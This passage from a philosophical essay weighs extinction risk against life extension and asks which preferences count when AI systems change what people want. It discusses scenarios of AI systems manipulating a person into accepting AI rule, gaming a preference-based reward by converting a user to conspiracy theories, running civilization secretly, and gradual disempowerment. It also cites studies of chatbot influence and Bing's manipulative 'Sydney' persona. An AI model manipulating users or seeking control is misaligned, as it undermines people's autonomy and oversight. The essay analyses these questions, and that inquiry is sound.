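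|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 33% | 8 months |
| 40 years | 94% | 20% | 11 months |
| 1,400 years | 49% | 1.4% | 7 years |
| 13,600 years | 9% | 0.15% | 27 years |

The delays grow because she loses less by waiting. She gets the extra centuries only if she lives until the launch, but her wish for humanity can come true after she dies.

A weak wish for humanity to survive has almost no effect on the limit. If humanity's survival is worth a thousandth of her remaining life to her, or about two weeks, the limit in the main case falls by a few thousandths of a percentage point. The effect is no larger if billions of people share the wish, since nearly all of them would also stand to gain the extra years.

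Even a strong wish to save humanity may lower the limit only a little. Someone who would give up her remaining 40 years to save humanity from certain extinction cares about it as much as most people care about anything, but that alone lowers the limit only to 94 per cent. To lower it to 49 per cent, she would have to be willing to die to make extinction about three percentage points less likely, and to lower it to 9 per cent, about 0.3 percentage points less likely. Irena might be willing to die for a reduction that small, but probably not many others would.

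The formula also assumes that humanity is safe without superintelligence, which Bostrom denies. If there is a 20 per cent chance that something else will wipe out humanity before 2500, and a successful launch would remove that danger, a person for whom humanity's survival is worth 13,600 years should accept a risk of up to 27 per cent instead of 9. On the same assumptions, someone who cared only about humanity's survival would accept up to 20 per cent if the only alternative were never to launch.

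Another difficulty comes from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could also mean the expected share of people who die. As one reader pointed out, the simple model then rates two launches as equally good. One has a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. The other is certain to kill 97 per cent of people, chosen at random, and gives the rest 1,400 years. Each person has the same life expectancy either way, but humanity would very probably end in the first case and could recover in the second. Anyone who gives humanity's survival any weight should think the first launch worse. The reader concluded that nobody should accept the first, since the second is plainly horrible.

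Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress isn't, even if the numbers are the same. He added that some people would also object to such unequal results. These are good reasons to treat the two launches differently, but neither reason concerns the end of humanity.

The calculation also ignores who is in charge afterwards. If superintelligence gave everyone 1,400 good years and secretly ran civilization, that would be a complete success in Bostrom's model. Ruth would disagree, because she wants people to direct their own civilization. But if she would give up only a month or two of her life for that, she should still prefer the launch. If the launch were certain to be safe and certain to end human control, it would leave her worse off only if she valued human control at more than 1,360 years of her life.

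### What a refusal would reveal

Häggström doubts that people would agree to anything like these risks. He expects that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, she wouldn't say 95 per cent, or 20, or even 1. She would be more likely to find the question absurd.

He may well be right, but her refusal could have several explanations. Suppose she would accept at most a 1 per cent risk. If each of the 1,400 years is worth as much to her as a year is now, humanity's survival must be worth 134,600 years to her:

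1,360 ÷ 0.01 − 1,400 = 134,600

But perhaps she gives humanity no weight and just doesn't want to live for centuries, so the 1,360 extra years are worth less to her than five months. She may also think that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's lives, which is a view about what people may do, not a measure of her own loss.

Bostrom allows for people valuing each additional year less than the one before. He notes that few of us would accept a coin toss that would either double our remaining lifespan or kill us immediately. Including this in his model reduces the range of cases in which an immediate launch is best, but doesn't change the general picture. He based the rate at which added years lose value on research in health economics. The rate would have to be much steeper for someone who found the idea of living for centuries repellent.

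We could separate her feelings about a long life from her feelings about humanity by offering her a private gamble first. An operation will either kill her or give her 1,400 years, and nobody else is at risk. If she would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent, the long life is worth twice as much to her as the 40 years she already has, or 80 ordinary years. Now suppose that if the operation fails, humanity will also die out painlessly in 2300. If she would then accept a risk of only 10 per cent, humanity's survival is worth 320 years to her:

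(80 − 40) ÷ 0.10 − 80 = 320

So a person who isn't very keen on living for centuries can reach a limit of 10 per cent with a much weaker concern for humanity than the table suggests. That concern is still strong, since it weighs eight times as much as the rest of her present life.

### Evidence from how people spend their money

Nobody seems to have asked people about such an operation, so the dispute about the strength of their concern has relied on how they behave. Much of the dispute began before Bostrom's paper, with a 2025 essay by Matthew Barnett for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of them want to delay AI because extinction would destroy a vast amount of future value. Barnett objected that AI systems could carry on civilization and might have lives just as valuable as ours. He thought the usual argument for delay therefore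 depended on attachment to the human species as a category. In the discussion that followed, he compared this attachment to that of a nationalist who cares more about the survival of the nation than about its people.

One reader answered with essentially the individualist explanation. People alive today overwhelmingly want humanity to continue, the reader wrote, and have no similar wish for AI descendants. Suppose a couple are deciding whether to have a baby or get a robot. Neither the baby nor the robot exists yet, so neither loses anything if the couple choose the other. But the couple want a baby, and going without one would be bad for them. In the same way, extinction would be bad because existing people don't want it, and nobody has to claim that humans are worth more than AI systems.

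Another reader thought this was too hasty. Whether the world contains humans or AI systems, they will have preferences of their own, and it matters how many go unfulfilled. The couple's wishes may be a good reason to choose the baby, but they don't settle the matter if the baby would be miserable and the robot wouldn't.

Barnett accepted that people want humanity to survive, but argued that this wish is typically not much stronger than their wish to stay alive. If people cared far more about humanity than about themselves, he reasoned, parents would set aside most of their income for their descendants or for humanity at large. Instead, people spend most of it on themselves and their children, and give or save comparatively little for later generations.

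If he is right, v might be between 40 and 1,400 years, and the limit in Bostrom's main case would be 94 per cent at the lower value and 49 per cent at the higher. Barnett suggested that people alive today had good reason to speed up AI if they thought the risk of extinction was low, such as below 15 per cent. With Bostrom's lifespans and no chance of a safer launch later, a 15 per cent risk would be too high only for someone who valued humanity's survival at more than about 7,700 years.

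Barnett also considered a ten-year pause in AI that would cut the risk of extinction from 2 per cent to 1. He assumed that AI could otherwise have saved everyone who died in those years, about 680 million people, or 8.3 per cent of the world's population. The pause would make an average person one percentage point less likely to be killed by AI, but she would face an 8.3 per cent chance of dying before it arrived. On those figures, the pause would be worth it to her only if she valued humanity's survival about seven times as much as her own 1,400-year life.

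The figures favour speed, because even excellent treatments would take time to reach everyone. The reader Barnett was answering expected a pause to reduce the risk by notably more than one percentage point a year, but agreed this was a more controversial assumption. A ten-year pause that cut the risk by ten points would be worth it to the average person even if she cared nothing about humanity's survival. So people who care equally about humanity can disagree about a pause.

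### Why people might save so little

One commenter on Bostrom's paper saw falling birth rates as a sign that people care less and less about having descendants at all, and noted that emissions keep rising after decades of debate about the climate. Another commenter, Habryka, pointed out that governments make climate policy for decades ahead and plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on amenities for the current population, and may even leave future generations worse off overall by running up debts.

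The main reply to Barnett is that saving money hardly affects whether humanity survives. If Joan's concern is worth 1,400 years of her life, and giving £1,000 to prevent pandemics lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, the gift is worth about a twentieth of a second of her life. If her concern is worth 13,600 years, the gift is worth less than half a second. In either case, it would be sensible for her to spend the money on a holiday, so we can't tell from her bank statements which figure is right.

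Saving is a poor test for another reason. Money left to posterity makes future people richer, but Joan hopes that there will be future people, and she may not mind much how rich they are. Birth rates are a poor test for a similar reason. With eight billion people alive, a couple who stop at one child aren't putting humanity at risk, and they may want humanity to last as much as their neighbours with four children do.

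In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues tested more directly whether people want humanity to last for reasons other than the welfare of those who would live. Participants preferred a long human history with few people alive at a time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter one. This is some evidence that people care about how long humanity lasts, but it doesn't show how many years of their own lives they would give up for it.

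A thought experiment by Barnett comes closer. In one scenario, everyone alive gets another hundred years in a utopia, then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens take over the Earth. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and then a completely different set of humans replaces them. He suspects that most people would much prefer the first, even though humanity ends. If so, they don't value humanity's survival as much as thousands of years of life.

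But the second scenario may not give people what they want. Samuel hopes for a world for his own descendants, and they would die with him. Panickssery is attached to a line in which each generation comes from the last, and the new humans would break it. A fairer version would let children survive the two terrible years and carry on. Many parents would probably find that choice much harder, though largely for their children's sake.

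Voting is better evidence than saving, because a law can commit everyone at once. If humanity's survival were worth 1,400 years of life to the average voter, a policy that lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be worth 1.4 years. People should then be demanding such policies, but surveys suggest that most give them fairly low priority. The reader who answered Barnett with the couple and the robot was sure that people would refuse to accept a significantly higher risk of extinction for a few extra years of life if they could vote on it directly. That may be true for a few years, but Bostrom's main case offers them 1,360.

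Voters may also doubt that a policy would work. In *How much do we value future generations*, Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2020) found that people said they cared about future generations and would accept a lower standard of living for their sake, but many of them opposed policies to reduce global warming or the national debt. A significant part of this apparent lack of concern came from distrust of what governments would achieve. Voters who strongly want humanity to survive might likewise oppose policies meant to protect it because they distrust government, but we couldn't tell them apart from distrustful voters who want it only weakly.

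## When AI changes what people want

Surveys and votes measure what people want at the time, but AI systems may later change what they want. In an online discussion of AI succession, one commenter imagined a future man who knows an AI system well and finds it compassionate, intelligent and poetic. He prefers it to any children he might have, so he lets it continue as his descendant. The commenter asked why people who expect to agree with this man in fifty years, and expect to be right to do so, shouldn't agree with him now.

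The question makes sense if the man is making a judgement. If you know that engineers will show next year that a bridge is unsafe, you should stay off it today. The question makes less sense if he is only reporting what he wants. Knowing that you will like olives at fifty is no reason to eat them at twenty. The commenter also made an exception for people who expect AI to trick them or get them addicted. Someone who thinks that only fulfilled preferences matter may struggle to justify that exception.

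Suppose that Ruth, who wants people to direct their own civilization, takes advice from AI systems for thirty years and comes to prefer that the AI systems direct it. They take over openly, and she is pleased. Unlike the citizens whose parliaments AI systems secretly ran, Ruth now has everything she wants. If she originally wanted people to be in charge only for as long as she cared about it, that wish has lapsed without being frustrated. By Chin and colleagues' definition, she has lost control if AI systems determined what she wants, but that leaves open whether the change was bad for her.

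### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a starving fox can't reach some ripe grapes, so he declares them sour. Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (1983) uses the fable to raise a problem for utilitarians who aim to satisfy people's wants as far as possible. If the fox thinks the grapes are sour, he loses nothing when someone keeps them from him. But he thinks so only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

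Elster called preferences like the fox's adaptive, meaning they have shifted to fit what is available. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, he thought this shift happened unconsciously, in response to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

The fox may be mistaken about the grapes, which a taste would correct, or he may have stopped liking grapes, which is not a mistake. Similarly, Ruth could have come to believe, wrongly, that people always governed badly, or she could know the history well and no longer care who governs. Better information would help her only if she were mistaken.

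Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. People who have long lived with hardship may learn to want very little, so having what they want is weak evidence that they are doing well. Martha Nussbaum gives the example of Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage and thought women had to put up with the abuse. She changed her mind after she left. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. She relies instead on a list of things that everyone should be able to do, whether or not they currently want to. One of them is taking part in political decisions, so Nussbaum could say that Ruth has lost something important even if she doesn't miss it.

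The philosopher Serene Khader worries that this way of talking insults people who are making sensible choices among bad options. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she thinks their preferences are a problem because they don't lead to flourishing lives, not because these people lack autonomy.

Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences. A pianist who isn't good enough for the concert stage may come to love teaching, and it would be strange to discount her love of it because she had no alternative. Bruckner's test is whether the person endorses the preference when she reflects on it. He admits that the test needs more work. People can endorse foolish things after a little reflection, but requiring them to reflect with full information would be too demanding. Ruth could pass his test. But if she has discussed everything important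 with AI systems for thirty years, they may also have shaped the way she reflects.

### How Ruth might have changed her mind

Adaptation is only one way in which Ruth could have come to prefer AI direction.

| Process | What happens to Ruth |
|---|---|
| Learning | She watches AI systems run her city well for years and thinks better of them |
| Persuasion | An AI system gives her arguments for AI direction, and she accepts them |
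| Adaptation | She sees no prospect of people regaining control and stops wanting it |
| Manipulation | An AI system works out what makes her feel incompetent and uses it to make her give up on self-government |

One way to tell these apart is to ask whether Ruth would keep her new preference if she knew how she had acquired it. She would probably keep it if she had learned from experience. If she had adapted, she might want human direction again as soon as it became possible. If she had been manipulated, she might give the preference up, since manipulation often works only while the victim doesn't notice. The test isn't perfect, because an addict can know how he became addicted and still want the drug.

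An outside observer would also find it hard to tell which process is at work. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes people whose moral decisions changed over several sessions. Some gradually relied on fewer features of each case. If they were working out what they really thought, an AI system should follow the change, but the same pattern could have had a cause that the system should ignore.

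*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that knows a user well could slowly shift her preferences in a commercially or politically valuable direction. The paper calls this "preference laundering". Goodin used almost the same phrase for removing bad preferences before adding up the rest. Here it means almost the opposite, because someone else's aim is counted as the user's own preference.

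### Eighty now and twenty in thirty years

Imagine that 80 out of 100 people now want human direction and 20 prefer AI direction. Thirty years later, when AI systems are ready to take over, the numbers have reversed. Everyone is still alive, and all the preferences are equally strong. Which preferences should decide whether the AI systems take over?

If we count the preferences people have now, human direction wins by 80 to 20, and AI systems gain nothing by changing people's minds. But most of the 100 will have to live under an arrangement they no longer want, which seems as unreasonable as holding Brandt's son to his roller-coaster ride. The protection may also be temporary, because if the same people follow the same rule in thirty years, they will count the preferences they have then and hand over control.

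*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies such rules in a mathematical model of an AI system whose actions can change the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that followed his original ambition would talk him into becoming a poet, then keep him at it however miserable he was.

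If we instead count the preferences people have when the outcome arrives, AI direction wins by 80 to 20. This respects the people who have to live with the result. But it also means that anyone who wants to do something unpopular can make it acceptable by changing enough minds first. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates this at −100 the first time and +100 each time after that, once he has converted. The total after three rounds is +100:

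−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

If the system's score depends on what Bob thinks at each moment, it scores highest by converting him, provided it runs for more than two rounds. Nobody has to intend this. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize engagement over time have roughly this kind of objective.

We could count only the preferences that people hold at both times. If 60 people switch to AI direction and nobody switches the other way, 20 people have wanted human direction throughout and 20 have wanted AI direction throughout, so the result is a tie. It is still a tie if some people switch the other way. For example, if 10 of the original supporters of AI direction switch to human direction, 70 people must switch to AI direction to produce the same totals, which leaves 10 constant supporters of each. This rule also ignores the people who changed their minds, although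 they are the reason for asking the question.

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which an AI system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. They acknowledge that doing nothing might often be the only option the rule allows. Kanwal and Tran (2026) make the same criticism in *Constructive Alignment*. For the 100 people, the rule would also require us to decide what doing nothing means, because if AI systems were already taking over, doing nothing would allow the takeover to continue.

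Finally, we could count only the preferences that people formed in acceptable conditions. If someone's preference changed in an unacceptable way, we would count their earlier one. Suppose that of the 60 people who switched, 25 had learned from experience and 15 had adapted, while AI systems had persuaded 10 and manipulated the other 10. The result would then depend on which of these changes are acceptable.

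| Preferences that count | For human direction | For AI direction |
|---|---|---|
| Those people have now | 80 | 20 |
| Those people have when the outcome arrives | 20 | 80 |
| Those people have at both times | 20 | 20 |
| Those formed acceptably, if only manipulation is unacceptable | 30 | 70 |
| The same, if adaptation is unacceptable too | 45 | 55 |
| The same, if persuasion by AI systems is also unacceptable | 55 | 45 |

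The outcome could therefore depend on whether AI systems are allowed to argue for their own rule. The preferences can't settle whether to allow this, because they are the same in the last three rows. Some of the original 80 may also have adapted their preferences to growing up in a world where only people had ever governed.

### Where a standard could come from

Carroll and colleagues found a similar gap in their model. They point out that if we change the story about Bob but keep the numbers the same, the influence can start to look desirable. Suppose the system gets him to exercise, which he hates at first and later enjoys. Most people would be glad for him. Carroll and colleagues also compared eight ways of deciding which preferences an AI system should serve. Each either permitted influence that seems objectionable or was too cautious to be practical.

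Kanwal and Tran think AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, and propose limits on that influence. One limit, reflective endorsement, requires that a person looking back at the end wouldn't prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. On its own, this would allow successful manipulation, because the person would look back with the preferences the manipulator gave her. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want limits on manipulation, and want changes in people's values to be soundly based on evidence. Their idea of well-being includes objective flourishing as well as fulfilled preferences, so they don't try to derive everything from what people want.

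The individualist's best answer is that people have preferences about how their own minds change. Ruth may be willing to change her mind because of what she sees, but not because an AI system has played on her insecurities. This is a wish about her own life, so Parfit's Success Theory counts it, and it is fulfilled or frustrated while she is alive. If an AI system manipulates her into preferring AI direction, it frustrates this wish, and she has lost something even if she ends up content and never finds out.

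An AI system could change this wish too. After thirty years, Ruth might say she was glad that it had manipulated her, and we would have to ask again which of her preferences count. The individualist could go by what Ruth wanted before the influence began, much as a patient can leave instructions before taking a drug that will affect her judgement. The reason would be that nobody should get to choose the standard for judging their own influence, but that is a principle of fairness that doesn't come from Ruth's preferences. Going by earlier preferences can also give bad results. Someone who grew up in a strict sect may want never to lose his faith, whatever the evidence, and we would then have to treat anything he learned against it as a harm to him.

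The individualist therefore has to appeal to more than preferences, perhaps to everyone's claim not to be deceived, to hear other views and to be able to refuse. These claims still belong to individuals, but they protect people's freedom to choose without favouring human over AI direction. If all 60 people had changed their minds through honest experience, AI direction would win by 80 to 20 and the individualist would not object, though a holist who values humanity's self-government might.

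In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) does object to such a future. He imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and makes people's decisions for them, as a guardian does for someone who can't manage alone. Krook compares the suggestion that these people might be happy to the claim that some slaves were happy. He cites Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Douglass's observation is a good reason to doubt apparent contentment, but it doesn't apply to people who really are content. Krook also assumes from the start that nothing could compensate for the loss of autonomy, so someone who would give up some autonomy for a much longer life can disagree.

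### What conversations with AI have changed so far

In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models classify the conversations. When people checked a sample, over 95 per cent of the models' ratings were within one step of the human ratings on a four-step scale from none to severe.

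The researchers mainly measured the potential for three kinds of harm. A conversation might give someone false beliefs, lead her to make value judgements that aren't really her own, or lead her to act against her values. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common, found in about one in 1,300 conversations. The rate for each of the other two was between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8 per cent.

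Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. For example, some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said it didn't sound like them. The researchers detected no cases in which a user had made a value judgement that wasn't her own.

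That result matters most here because Ruth's change of mind is about values. But it is weak evidence that such changes don't happen. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they would usually have missed a change that took months. They could also recognize a change only if the user showed signs of it in the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed without her noticing would have shown none.

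Users' ratings support the worry about counting only the preferences people have after the outcome. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share of positive ratings was higher than average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and for those in which the user seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was lower than average when users had acted against their values, probably because many of them regretted it. A company that trained its AI on such ratings could therefore reward it for misleading people without their noticing. But when Sharma and colleagues tested one model that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people will prefer, it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged harmful answers.

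Experiments can show more directly whether AI changes people's opinions. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) recruited nearly 77,000 people in Britain for experiments in which AI models argued about political issues. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained. A month is a long time for one conversation to have an effect, but it is much shorter than Ruth's thirty years, during which AI systems could repeat their arguments any number of times.

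Opinions about who should direct civilization are probably weak, which may make them especially easy to change. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that making a choice can change what people prefer, mostly when their preferences were weak or uncertain. If people get used to letting AI systems make smaller decisions, they may conclude that they never cared who made the larger ones.

### Culture and people born later

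AI could also change what people want without persuading anyone in particular. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces people in one role after another. They describe culture as a process in which ideas and customs compete to spread. Until now, all ideas and customs have needed people to spread them, so customs that badly damaged a community tended to die out with it.

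This check would weaken if AI systems created, selected and passed on much of the culture. An idea could then spread because AI systems could easily interpret and repeat it, even if it was bad for people. AI systems could also produce and test new ideas faster than people learned to resist the harmful ones. People would still have good reasons to use AI, because it can offer more patience and affection than most of them get from others, and anyone who avoided it might struggle to follow what everyone else was watching and discussing.

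Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and companies trained later models on text that included the character. Models from other companies can now behave the same way after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues say the actual harm was small.

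Much of the rest is conjecture about what might happen if people's part in culture kept shrinking. AI companions exist, and people already use AI to write songs and stories. But the paper doesn't measure whether AI is moving people's values in a direction they would have rejected, or test whether they could notice and correct this.

Kulveit and colleagues call a social system aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. By that definition, a culture that taught everyone to want direction from AI and then provided it would be very well aligned. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that culture shapes what people want, but reply that we can still ask how culture affects people's welfare. This reply works only if welfare is more than getting what one wants.

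Over a longer period, support for human direction could fall from 80 to 20 without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 75 of the 100 people die, including 60 of those who wanted human direction. The 25 survivors still favour it by 20 to 5, but 75 people born since then prefer AI direction because they grew up with it. These younger people had no earlier preference to restore, and they had no wish about how their values should form until their upbringing had formed them. An individualist could say that they had a claim to learn that people once governed themselves, and to consider whether they would like to. If they learn this and still prefer AI direction, then AI direction frustrates only the wishes of the 20 survivors who favour human direction and, if the wishes of the dead count, those of the 60 who died.
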